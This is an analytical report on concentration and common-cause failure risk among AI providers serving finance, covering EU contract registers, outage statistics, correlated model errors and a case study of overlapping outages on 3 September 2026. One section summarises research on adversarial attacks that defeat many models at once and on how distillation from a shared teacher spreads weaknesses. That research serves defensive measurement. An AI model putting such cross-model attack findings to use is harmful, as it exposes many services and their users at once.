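### The European Union's register of contracts

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of all their contracts for information and communication technology (ICT) services and to give it to their supervisors. An AI system that supports a financial service counts as ICT under the Act, as Shelby points out, so a contract with a model provider belongs in the register.

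The register follows a standard format, which lets authorities combine entries from different firms. For each contract, the firm lists the supplier, the type of service and the business functions that depend on it, and must say whether each function is critical or important. If the service supports a critical or important function, the firm also rates how easily it could replace the supplier, on a four-step scale from "easily substitutable" to "not substitutable". It records whether it has an exit plan, whether it has identified an alternative supplier and how much harm losing the service would do.

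The register has a separate part for subcontractors. The direct supplier has rank 1, its subcontractor rank 2, and so on down the chain. Firms do not have to list every company, but for services that support critical or important functions, they must list the subcontractors whose disruption would harm the security or continuity of the service.

Suppose the ten invented firms were in the EU and filled in their registers correctly. Firms 1, 5, 6 and 7 have critical applications, so each would list the owner of data centre P below its model provider. An authority that combined the registers would find P's owner under four of the five critical applications. Firms 2, 3 and 4 also depend on P, but they use A for less important work and could leave P's owner out. The authority would then count four firms that depend on P instead of seven.

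The register's format is demanding. In 2024, before the requirement took effect, the EU's three financial supervisory authorities ran a trial with about a thousand volunteer firms. Only 6.5% of the registers passed all 116 data-quality checks, though half of the rest failed fewer than five. Firms have had more practice since then, but automatic checks can find only missing or badly formed entries, so they miss cases where a provider has moved its model to another data centre or a firm has marked a supplier as easy to replace without ever trying to replace it.

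A register of contracts also misses suppliers that firms use without a contract. The Financial Stability Board points out that financial firms often use pre-trained models and open-source libraries without a formal agreement, and have little recourse if these contain a serious fault. If a bank downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines, the register may list the company that maintains the machines but not the model's developer. This omission matters less for outages than for hidden flaws in a model that hundreds of banks have copied.

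### Can firms judge their own dependence?

Nearly all these measures depend on what firms know about their suppliers, and the British survey gives reason to doubt that they know enough. Only 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of their third-party AI systems, compared with 77% for systems they had developed themselves. Wraight adds that 81% relied on vendors' assurances and contracts instead. The survey was voluntary, according to Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026), so firms with a poor grasp of their AI systems may have been less likely to answer. Firms may also have a motive to understate how critical a service is, because a critical service brings more testing, paperwork and questions from the supervisor.

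Supervisors can defend using firms' own ratings because nobody else is better placed to judge. An outsider may know that a bank uses Claude or ChatGPT, but only the bank knows whether its mortgage desk would stop without it. The Financial Stability Board suggests following up surveys with interviews and closer supervision of individual firms, rather than taking the ratings on trust. That seems right for criticality, which a supervisor can check by asking to see the fallback in use. It helps less with shared subcontractors, because the bank may know no more about them than the supervisor does.

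A second difficulty is that no single supervisor oversees all of a supplier's customers. A British authority can question British financial firms, but the same model may also serve banks in Tokyo and hospitals in Leeds. Even a complete survey of British finance would therefore undercount the organisations trying to switch suppliers during an outage. The Board's decisions do not bind its members, but it encourages authorities to share data with other domestic regulators and to agree on definitions across borders. It has also published a common format for reporting incidents, which could help match reports of the same failure from different countries.

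AI developers are mostly outside financial supervision. Britain can bring a supplier under direct oversight by designating it a critical third party, but the four companies it has designated so far are all cloud providers (Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle). Starting with cloud companies is defensible. In the invented sector, overseeing P would cover four of the five critical applications, more than overseeing any one model provider would. But an inspector at P would have no reason to notice a faulty update to B's model, which could disrupt three critical applications while the data centre worked normally.

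British authorities say they are dealing with the problem under existing rules. Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England of waiting to see what would happen. Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected that description in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. The Bank's AI Consortium has made concentration among model providers one of its main subjects, and in January 2026 the FCA began a review that raised the financial sector's reliance on a few AI infrastructure companies, according to Shelby. In May the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury issued a joint statement on advanced AI and cyber resilience. It reinforced existing expectations of firms, including supplier oversight and recovery plans, but introduced no new rules.

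The authorities' main argument for this approach is that a bank remains responsible for its services whoever supplies them. It must do its own checks and keep its own contingency plans, so rules that apply equally to all technology already cover AI. This gives each bank a reason to prepare for losing its supplier, but the bank may not know that its backup supplier rents space in the same building as its main one, or that many other banks plan to use the same backup.

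Supervisors can use past outages to test firms' ratings without relying on the firms' opinions. The Financial Stability Board cites a 2024 working paper by Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao that found links between ChatGPT outages and changes in trading volume, price variance and the gap between buying and selling prices. Some investors were evidently relying on ChatGPT. A supervisor could make the same comparison inside a bank. If the bank's backlog of unchecked payments grew every time a model went down, the bank would be wrong to rate that model as unimportant.

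## Measuring how often AI services fail together

Two suppliers that share a weakness will sometimes fail together, even if nobody has mapped the connection between them. In the invented sector, model providers A and B both run in data centre P. A firm that had never heard of P could still notice that A and B tended to stop at the same time. This is the argument for measuring joint failure directly instead of inferring it from market shares, supply maps or contracts. Direct measurement can also reveal weaknesses that no list of suppliers would show, such as shared gaps in the training data of two rival models.

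Researchers have looked for services that go offline together, models that give the same wrong answers, and attacks that work on many models at once. In each case they compare the observed overlap with what they would expect by chance, and most disputes are about how to calculate the expected overlap.

### Chance overlap and the beta factor

In firm 1's fault tree, A and B are each down about 0.7% of the time, including failures of their data centre. If their failures were independent, both would be down at once only 0.0049% of the time, or 26 minutes a year.

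Reliability engineers use the beta-factor model to allow for common causes. Beta (β) is the fraction of each component's failures that come from a shared cause and so stop both. The rest are independent. If each component is down a fraction p of the time:

both down = βp + [(1 − β)p]²

If two services each fail with probability 0.7% and a tenth of those failures are shared, the probability that both fail at once is 0.0007 + 0.0063², or about 0.074%. This is about fifteen times the 0.0049% expected if their failures were independent.

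| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Both down, hours a year | Multiple of the independent figure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 1% | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| 10% | 6.5 | 15 |
| 29% | 17.7 | 41 |

The last row shows the actual situation of A and B. Data centre P is down 0.2% of the time, which accounts for 29% of each provider's downtime. The beta-factor model gives the same result as the fault tree for the loss of both providers, but the analyst needs only a record of when A and B were down and doesn't have to know that P exists.

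However, β does not identify the shared cause or how to remove it. The simplest version of the model also assumes that a shared cause stops every component in the group. It would therefore give the wrong answer for A, B and C together, because a fire at P would leave C running.

### What the outage records show

Most large AI companies publish a status page with a history of their outages. Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, collected these histories up to August 2024 for eight services from OpenAI, Anthropic and the chatbot company Character.AI. The table gives their figures for five of the services. An incident is any operational problem the company reported, including minor ones.

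| Service | Days between incidents, mean (median) | Hours to resolve, mean (median) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 4.0 (2.0) | 3.6 (1.3) |
| Claude | 4.8 (1.7) | 3.2 (0.9) |
| OpenAI's API | 5.6 (2.0) | 2.6 (1.2) |
| Anthropic's API | 5.2 (2.1) | 2.8 (0.8) |
| Character.AI | 8.7 (3.9) | 4.0 (1.0) |

The mean incident length and the mean gap between incidents are much higher than the medians because a few incidents lasted more than a day and some gaps lasted weeks. The choice of average can reverse a comparison between services. Claude had the shorter median gap, but ChatGPT had the shorter mean gap.

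Chu and colleagues then counted the days on which two services both had an outage. Services from the same company often failed on the same day. Claude had outages on 29 days, and Anthropic's API also had one on 24 of those days, compared with about two expected by chance. ChatGPT and OpenAI's API both had outages on 31 days, compared with about five expected by chance. Using one of a company's products as the backup for another therefore gives a firm little protection.

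The overlap between companies was much smaller. ChatGPT and Claude shared seven outage days. The researchers saw no correlation across providers and suggested that customers could use one company's service as a backup for another's.

The outage records of ChatGPT and Claude are consistent with independent failures, but also with a modest shared cause. Claude had outages on 29 days, and ChatGPT also had one on seven of those days. Because ChatGPT had an outage on about 11% of all days, chance alone would produce an overlap of about three days, and an overlap of seven or more only about one time in 25. But both companies had more incidents on weekdays, when more people use their services for work, and this makes overlap more likely. If neither had ever failed on a weekend, the expected overlap would rise to 4.5 days, and seven or more would occur by chance about one time in six.

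Anthropic and Character.AI both used Google's cloud, so a supply map would connect them. Yet Claude and Character.AI shared no outage days. By chance, they would share two on average and none about one time in eight, so this is weak evidence that the shared cloud did not matter.

Counting by the day is also crude, because a typical incident took only about an hour to resolve. If ChatGPT failed in the morning and Claude in the evening, a customer of both could still have had at least one service working all day. A firm choosing a backup needs to know how many hours both were down.

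A newer registry could provide this. *AIDA* (Wu, 2026) combines status pages, archived copies and other reports into 5,868 separate incidents at 30 AI, cloud and software providers from January 2025 to October 2026. Merging duplicates mattered because one company had opened 35 hourly reports for a single outage. Among companies that make their own models, Wu found 709 disruptions that affected developers and lasted between one hour and a day. These disruptions totaled 838 hours at Anthropic and 887 at OpenAI, or about 5% of the period for each, though many were partial faults that left most users unaffected.

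If the two companies' disruptions were independent, they would have coincided for about 46 hours over the 22 months. Wu gives no figure for the actual overlap. Other researchers could calculate it from the public data, but they would need to adjust for working hours, as with the daily counts.

The registry also records causes, but 95% of the status reports gave none. Of the disruptions with a stated cause, 27% came from a cloud supplier, 20% from a new release or a changed setting, and 19% from too much demand. If causes were missing for the same share of the 709 disruptions, the 27% represents only about ten of them. Companies may also be more willing to explain a failure when they can blame a supplier. If the stated causes were typical, and every cloud failure stopped two rivals at once, shared clouds would give a β of 0.27.

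Studies done inside the companies use better information. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that infrastructure was the main cause of the Microsoft incidents it examined. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorted 156 serious incidents into failures of infrastructure, model configuration, the software that runs the model, and operations. These categories could help an analyst estimate β, because rivals may share infrastructure or software, whereas a wrong setting for one company's model should affect only that company.

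Any estimate of how often AI services fail together will quickly go out of date. The network-testing company Ookla counted days on which users reported more than ten times the usual number of problems with an AI app. For four major apps, the total rose from six in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, according to ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*. Claude had 39 of those 51 days. Since that was 39 days out of 90, about five of the other apps' twelve bad days would fall on the same dates by chance. An analyst who used the 2025 rate to calculate how many overlaps to expect would wrongly attribute these overlaps to a shared cause.

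An outage at one provider also disrupts its customers simultaneously. Wu studied how such outages affected automated trading on Ethereum, a public blockchain that records new trading programs and their trades. On the day of an eight-hour disruption at Anthropic or OpenAI, the number of accounts releasing a new trading program fell by about a third, while existing programs kept trading at their normal rate. The evidence is indirect because the blockchain does not record who uses AI tools, but it suggests that these traders depended on AI to write their software and not to run it.

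### The outages of November 2026

In November 2026, a run of failures in the United States seemed to many people to have a common cause. Microsoft 365 was disrupted for nearly 24 hours from 12 November, and airlines cancelled 12,462 flights on 13 November, according to EconoTimes' *Separate U.S. Technology Failures Disrupt Flights, Email and Banking* (2026). The nationwide halt to flights was the longest since the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to The Straits Times' *As string of tech outages raises alarm, Trump says everything is ‘fine’* (2026). Banks and the National Security Agency (NSA) also had outages before the run ended on 17 November.

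EconoTimes reported that officials had no evidence of a connection between the outages, and according to ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026), officials insisted that cyberattacks were not to blame. The failures may still have been related, but a cluster is weaker evidence of a link than it seems. If outages big enough for the national news occurred independently, at an average of one a week, a week with four or more would occur about once a year.

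People also tend to notice a cluster before deciding which events belong to it. For example, they might group airline, email and banking failures that have little in common except that they happened in the same week. Once the public is worried, newspapers also report smaller faults that they would normally ignore. A fair test requires choosing the services and the period in advance, then counting the overlapping failures.

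The outages may still have been indirectly linked. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that organisations were hurrying to fix software flaws that AI had found, and that such fixes can themselves cause faults. The director of national intelligence blamed the NSA's outage on this kind of work. A shared rush to install fixes could make failures more common everywhere for a few weeks, even among organisations that share no supplier.

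### Models that make the same mistakes

Two services can also fail together while both are running normally. If a bank uses one model to assess a loan and another to check the result, the check won't catch a mistake that both models make.

Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan set out the theory of "algorithmic monoculture" in 2021. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) summarises the result that a shared scoring rule can look best to each organisation and still leave society worse off than varied, less precise judgements would. Suppose three banks each wrongly reject 10% of sound applicants. If their errors are independent, one sound applicant in a thousand is rejected by all three, compared with one in ten if they all use the same model.

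Cohen and colleagues measure joint failure as the probability that every model gets the same case wrong. They also show how separate models can fail on the same group of people. If a group makes up a fraction p of the population, a random sample of n people contains nobody from that group with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a group of one in a thousand and a sample of 1,000, this is 37%. Every model trained on a sample that omits the group may then reject its members. Retraining on the same data can remove errors caused by randomness in training, but not errors caused by missing data.

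Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for shared errors in existing models. They used three sets of answers:

- 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions, from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face
- 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, from Stanford University's HELM leaderboard
- 20 models that rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions

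For each pair of models, the researchers took the multiple-choice questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer. On HELM the average was 60%, compared with a third if the models had picked wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face's questions, most of which had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

Models were more likely to make the same errors if they came from the same company, had the same basic design or were similar in size. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed. The researchers knew of no public statement connecting the two. A result like this can give a customer reason to ask about a relationship that supply maps don't show.

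However, the 60% figure does not show how often two models err on the same question. They could choose the same wrong answer whenever they both err, but rarely both err. A firm that wants to use a second model to check the first needs to know how many of the first model's errors the second would repeat.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Part of this gap is reasonable, since every firm had the same job description and some applicants were presumably a poor fit. The simulation doesn't measure how many rejections were mistakes, but it shows that 20 firms using different models give applicants far fewer than 20 independent chances.

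### Adjusting agreement for chance

Two accurate models will agree most of the time just because both are usually right. A chance-adjusted measure removes this effect:

adjusted agreement = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Adjusted agreement is 0 when the models agree as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. Suppose two models each answer 90 of 100 four-option questions correctly. Both are right on 85, only one is right on ten, and both are wrong on five, so they agree on 90 questions. If the models were independent, we would expect both to be right on 81 and both to be wrong on one, for agreement on 82. Their adjusted agreement is therefore (90 − 82) / (100 − 82), or 0.44.

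That calculation counts two different wrong answers as agreement. Goel and colleagues proposed a stricter measure in 2025 that counts them as disagreement. If the two models chose the same wrong answer on three of the five questions that both missed, they agreed on 88 questions. Chance alone would produce 81.3 agreements, so the adjusted agreement falls to 0.36. The full measure also uses the probability that each model assigns to every option, so it can reflect cases where two models were nearly undecided between the same answers.

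A poorly chosen baseline can produce high correlations. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research on human forecasters. At that level, averaging three equally good forecasters reduces random error only as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones.

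But Spiro measured an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Two people who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors even if they had never met. Some of the 0.77 correlation therefore comes from the method. Human forecasts on the same 568 questions, analysed in the same way, would be a better comparison than a range from earlier research.

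### Attacks that work on many models

A security flaw may do no harm for years and then let one attacker disable or misuse many services in a day. Outage records don't help researchers detect such a flaw before an attack, so they have to test the models.

Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, proposed a measure for a whole group of models. An attack here is an input designed to make a model misbehave. Systemic adversarial robustness is the smallest number of different attacks needed to defeat a chosen fraction of the group, divided by the number of models:

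systemic robustness = (fewest attacks needed) / (number of models)

The score is 1/8 if one attack defeats all eight models in a group, and 1 if each model needs its own attack. The usual tests would miss this difference because they measure how easily each model fails or how far one attack spreads. Finding the fewest attacks needed to defeat every model is impractical for large groups, so the researchers looked for an attack that defeated as many models as possible, set those models aside and repeated the search on the rest. This can overestimate the number needed, since a better search might find an attack that defeats more models.

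They compared groups of open-weight models before and after training them on answers written by a stronger "teacher" model, a common way to improve cheaper models. The first teacher was DeepSeek-R1 and the second was a Claude Opus model. The table shows the average number of attacks needed to defeat every model in the group.

| Group | Before | After training on DeepSeek-R1 | After further training on Claude Opus |
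|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, five of them from one family | 3.3 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| Eight models from five developers | 5.4 | 4.1 | 3.8 |

In a third group, made up of ten small models, systemic robustness fell by 15% while the models' average individual robustness fell by 5%. A developer that tested only its own model would have noticed little change, even though the group had become easier to attack.

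The comparison does not fully isolate the teacher's influence, because all the models in a group had the same extra training, and any shared training might make their weaknesses more alike. The attackers also had full access to the models, whereas a commercial service may add filters that block an attack. The results are good evidence that shared training can spread a weakness, but they don't show how many commercial services one attack could disrupt.

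### What would independence look like?

All these comparisons depend on an assumption about how independent services or models would behave. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue that no such assumption is neutral. Garg and Raghavan helped develop the field they are criticizing. Garg worked on the study by Kim and colleagues, and Raghavan worked on the original theory.

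Differences in question difficulty can make two models fail together more often than their accuracy alone would suggest. Suppose a test has 50 easy questions, which both models always answer correctly, and 50 hard ones, on which each model has a 60% chance of being right. Each model scores 80% on average, so a baseline that uses only accuracy predicts that both will be wrong on 4% of questions (0.2²). Both are actually wrong on 8% (half of 0.4²), even though neither model influences the other and their errors on each question are independent.

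To allow for this, Jo and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates the probability that model j answers question i correctly:

P(correct) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the question is, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ converts the total into a probability. When the researchers applied this formula to the two leaderboards Kim and colleagues had used, most of the excess correlations shrank substantially, and some became slightly negative.

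The result also depends on which models the analyst includes, because a shared weakness is hardest to detect when every model in the comparison has it. When Jo and colleagues estimated question difficulty from OpenAI's models alone, any question that all of them missed was treated as hard, and the models seemed almost independent of one another. The correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared after the researchers added other companies' models, some of which answered those questions correctly. The same thing happened with 40 similar models trained to predict people's incomes.

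The researchers also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain any pattern of agreement as independent behaviour. More data cannot settle which baseline to use, so the analyst has to justify the choice by the purpose of the measurement.

A firm deciding whether B can check A's work mostly doesn't need to adjust for difficulty. If both models fail on complicated claims, the check fails on those claims whatever the reason. The firm should count how often both models are wrong on a sample of its own cases. The adjustment becomes useful when the firm is considering a different second model. If the shared errors come from hard cases, most other models will probably fail on those cases too, but errors that come from shared training might disappear with a model from another developer.

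The same reasoning applies to outages. Every provider is more likely to have an outage on a busy weekday, much as every model is more likely to get a hard question wrong. Adjusting for weekdays makes ChatGPT and Claude outages look more independent, but a customer who needs a backup on a busy weekday still faces a higher risk that both services are down.

### When joint failures are rare

Even with an agreed baseline, the rate of serious joint failures is hard to estimate because few have been recorded. If such failures occur at a constant rate and none is seen in n years, the rate could be as high as 3/n a year at 95% confidence. Two years without a joint failure are therefore consistent with a rate of up to 1.5 a year. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in ten years would take 30 years without a failure. ChatGPT is only four years old, and AI companies change their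 models and data centres so often that the rate may not stay constant for 30 years.

The problem is worst for long, infrequent outages. If all of data centre P's downtime came from a week-long failure about once a decade, a two-year record would miss it about four times out of five. An analyst whose record missed it would set β to zero and expect A and B to be down together for 13 minutes a year, when the true average is nearly 18 hours. An engineer who knew that both providers rented space in P would include its failure in the fault tree even if it had never happened.

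## Whether shared dependencies can be seen from outside: the outages of 3 September 2026

An engineer can put data centre P in a fault tree only after learning that providers A and B both rent space there. Every other measure also needs a record of who depends on whom, and researchers disagree about where to get it. Cen and colleagues built their map of the AI industry from public documents, whereas financial supervisors rely mostly on questionnaires and registers that outsiders never see. The outages of 3 September 2026 are a good test of what public information can reveal, because Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all failed within about an hour and a half, journalists covered the outages closely, and the maker of Claude had already announced that it rented computing power from the maker of Grok.

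### The order of events

Anthropic began reporting a partial outage of Claude at 6:23 a.m. Pacific time, according to WIRED. Grok followed at 6:30. ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex began to fail more than an hour later.

| Service | Reported start | Reported end | Cause the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:23, 6:26 or about 6:30 | 9:16 | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 6:30 | 10:05 or 10:07 | An outage at SpaceXAI's Memphis computing centre |
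| ChatGPT and Codex | About 7:30, 7:43 or 7:58 | 8:17, 9:15 or 9:55 | A "routing error" |

The three start times for ChatGPT describe different events. Users began complaining to the website Downdetector at about 7:30, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). OpenAI's spokesperson told WIRED that the routing error started at about 7:43. OpenAI posted the first notice on its status page at 7:58, according to the copy in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026).

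The end times differ for similar reasons. OpenAI's spokesperson said that engineers had applied a fix by about 8:17, but the status page did not mark the incident as resolved until 9:55. Xinhua reported that the page also showed a second period of errors. This may have been a separate fault, or the same incident may have continued, since the logged incident began before 8:17.

Anthropic's log, as copied in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), has more detail. At 6:41, 15 minutes after the log's first entry, the company said it had identified the cause. It then listed the affected models, which included several versions of Mythos, Fable and Opus. By 8:25 only Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 still had problems.

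Grok's status page showed failures in both its US East and US West services, according to Xinhua. The Memphis outage suggests that both services depended on the same site, although a customer might have expected one region to keep working when the other failed.

### What outsiders knew about Memphis

When Anthropic announced its lease of all of Colossus 1 on 6 May 2026, it said the site had more than 220,000 chips but gave no price, length or exit terms (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic and SpaceX*, 2026). SpaceX disclosed those details two weeks later in its stock market listing documents. Besides the 90-day exit clause, the documents showed that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026).

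According to the same documents, quoted by Willison (2026), the rented capacity was "across COLOSSUS and COLOSSUS II". Early press accounts that Claude used one building and Grok the other were therefore out of date within two weeks. By June, the two companies' agreements covered about 325,000 chips across both sites. Willison noted in an update to an earlier post that Google had also bought capacity from SpaceX's AI arm.

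After the outage, SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners" but didn't name them or say which of its two Memphis sites had failed. News reports named the Colossus 1 lease as the possible link with Claude. But if Anthropic had all of Colossus 1, a failure there alone should have left Grok running. Grok's failure suggests that the problem was at Colossus 2, or in something that both sites need, such as a power line.

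The two sites were probably not working as a single system. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that SpaceX had struggled with delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres. An analyst who had mapped only the well-known lease could have identified the landlord correctly but picked the wrong site.

About a week later, *SpaceX全面调整AI数据中心建设模式* (杨), a Chinese article that draws on reporting by the technology news site The Information, gave a fuller account. It said that construction work had accidentally affected a power line. It also said that SpaceX's first two data centres had opened with only a fraction of the backup equipment that other large cloud companies install, so one equipment failure could stop a whole cluster of chips.

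The article also states that SpaceX acknowledged knock-on effects on customers such as Anthropic and Google. If that is correct, Claude and Grok shared a cause. But SpaceXAI did not name any customers in its public apology, and Anthropic did not name an outside supplier in its statement at the time. No company has publicly confirmed a common cause for the three outages.

### Shared site, displaced users or coincidence?

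A shared site is the best explanation for the Claude and Grok outages. The two failed within minutes of each other, Anthropic rented computing from the company whose site had failed, and that company said its partners were affected. Claude's failure was also partial, as one would expect if it lost some of its machines and kept others. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic also rents from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and has built software that moves work between its suppliers' chips.

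A power failure could still explain both outages, even though Claude's reported start time is seven minutes earlier than Grok's. SpaceXAI has given a start time for Grok's outage but not for the loss of power, so the power may have failed before Claude's errors began. Anthropic may have detected its errors sooner than SpaceXAI did.

Outside observers can't identify the cause of an outage from a "529 Overloaded" error, because either a loss of machines or a rush of users could produce it. The monitoring company IsDown reported these errors in *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) and took them as a sign that Claude was short of capacity. But users had seen the same message during an outage ten days earlier, according to The Next Web's *Claude outage hits multiple models again*.

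No public evidence links ChatGPT's outage to Memphis. Some users on X suggested that people who could not reach Claude or Grok had moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*. The order of events is consistent with this, and OpenAI's explanation doesn't rule it out, because a routing fault and heavy traffic can combine. On 14 July, OpenAI had accidentally sent ChatGPT's web traffic to a small part of its available capacity, which became overloaded (OpenAI, 2026). A fault like that would do more damage on a morning with extra users.

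The recovery fits the displaced-user explanation less well. OpenAI said its fix was in place by 8:17, when Claude and Grok were both still failing. If displaced users had been the main cause, ChatGPT should have stayed under heavy load for longer, unless the fix also added capacity. The later end time in the status log weakens this argument, since some users may have had trouble until 9:55.

Coincidence is much more plausible for ChatGPT than for Claude. Suppose Claude has one serious incident on 43% of days, the share of days in early 2026 on which Ookla counted unusually many user reports, and that every incident starts within the same eight busy hours. The chance of one starting within seven minutes of Grok's is then about 1 in 80. If ChatGPT has an incident every four days, as Chu and colleagues found in older records, the chance of one starting between 6:23 and 10:05 is about 1 in 9.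 These figures are rough, and people examined that morning because the failures overlapped, which makes any coincidence look more surprising than it is. According to Rigsby's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Hit by Widespread AI Outages*, ChatGPT had also had another outage that Monday.

The most likely explanation is that the Memphis failure stopped Grok and part of Claude, while ChatGPT had a separate fault that users switching from the other two may have made worse. The companies have records that could be used to test this.

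| Explanation | Records needed | What they would show if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Shared site | Power logs from Memphis and a list of the machines running Claude each minute | Claude's machines in Memphis stop together just before its errors begin |
| Users moving to rivals | ChatGPT's requests per minute from 6:20 | Traffic rises well above a normal Thursday's before 7:43 |
| Coincidence | Each company's log of faults and software changes | Each service has its own trigger, and ChatGPT's traffic is normal beforehand |

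A fourth possibility is a supplier that nobody has identified. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud reported no outages that day, and the network company Cloudflare told ITPro that its services were working normally. This makes a large cloud or network failure unlikely, but smaller suppliers may have no public status page.

### Mistakes in the published accounts

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a public database of AI incidents. An AI-generated entry in it, *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026), lists Google's Gemini among the outages "confirmed by the companies". Google confirmed no Gemini outage, and its cloud service history had no Gemini incident for 3 September, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*. The evidence for a Gemini outage was a spike in user reports,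 which 9to5Google noted was soon falling.

CircleID was cautious about Gemini but called Grok "the earliest confirmed failure", although Claude had failed seven minutes earlier by the times it reported. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, withdrew its first account of a cascade the same day it published it.

Such errors can carry over into measures of concentration risk. A researcher who used the OECD entry as data would count four services failing together instead of three, and one who relied on CircleID's order of events would miss the main problem with the shared-site explanation. A researcher who recorded ChatGPT as dependent on Memphis would be adding a dependency without evidence.

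### Reasons for secrecy

Providers have good reasons to keep some of this information private. Anthropic's main cloud suppliers also sell competing AI products, and Forlini reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that they could "gain insight" into its computing needs and use it in their own plans. A company that published how much it rented at each site would give the same information to every rival and weaken its position when negotiating its next lease.

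Security is another reason. Anyone who wanted to disrupt the service or steal the model would benefit from a list showing which building runs which model, where the power enters and which network links have no backup. Publishing such a list might therefore make a common-cause failure more likely.

But these arguments are much stronger for some facts than for others. Anthropic had already announced the building's name, the power it would use and the number of chips, so confirming whether a failure in Memphis had affected Claude would have told an attacker little. Secrecy about the cause of an outage also protects a provider from embarrassed customers and claims for compensation, but that doesn't give customers a reason to accept it.

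### Disclosure in contracts

A customer can ask its provider to list the sites and suppliers it uses and to report any changes. The EU already requires financial firms to record this kind of information in a register of contracts for the subcontractors behind important services. A large bank might get a full answer, but a small company that buys access to Claude with a credit card has no power to negotiate. The provider may also have promised its suppliers confidentiality.

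Even a full list might have been little use to a bank on 3 September. Anthropic can move work between suppliers, so the bank could have learned from the list that Claude sometimes ran in Memphis, but not how much of the bank's work was there at 6:23 that morning. The bank would do better to ask how the service would perform if the provider lost its largest site, and for evidence from a test.

Stock market rules are meant to inform investors, but they also reveal some of these contracts. In June, SpaceX argued to the American securities regulator that it did not have to file its agreements with Anthropic because it could easily find other customers for the capacity and either side could leave on 90 days' notice. SpaceX's later reports mention a "Customer B", which accounted for 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter. Bloomberg reported in October that this customer was Anthropic, according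 to Cape Fear Advisors.

The current terms became public only when Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October. Anthropic had agreed to pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion into 2029, at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity. Neither side can now give the 90 days' notice until January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other. A customer relying on the June documents would have thought Anthropic could lose the capacity by early November, and would have underestimated how much Anthropic rented.

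An unused right to withdraw computing power is even harder to see from outside. Musk's stated right to take back computing power from a customer whose AI harms humanity would not appear in any outage record until he used it. SpaceX argued against filing the contracts, so outsiders also can't easily check whether they contain such a right, what counts as harm or how much warning Anthropic would get.

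### Incident reports in a common format

Companies already publish some useful incident reports. OpenAI's services had errors for much of 23 July, and OpenAI (2026) later gave the times, the affected products and the cause, which was failed network maintenance at an "infrastructure provider". The provider's automatic defences against attack then caused a second wave of disruption. BTW Media reported that, during the incident, OpenAI said it was working with an outside supplier but did not name it.

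The provider's name matters for measuring concentration. If two AI companies each blamed an unnamed infrastructure provider on the same morning, an outsider could not tell whether they meant the same one. A regulator could solve this without publishing names by giving each provider a code and using it in every report.

The Financial Stability Board's Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE) gives financial firms and authorities a common way to describe operational incidents. A similar format for AI providers could have separate entries for when users were first affected, when the provider noticed and when it told the public. Those entries would have removed most of the confusion over when ChatGPT's outage began. The format could also record which site failed, which supplier ran it and what share of requests received an error.

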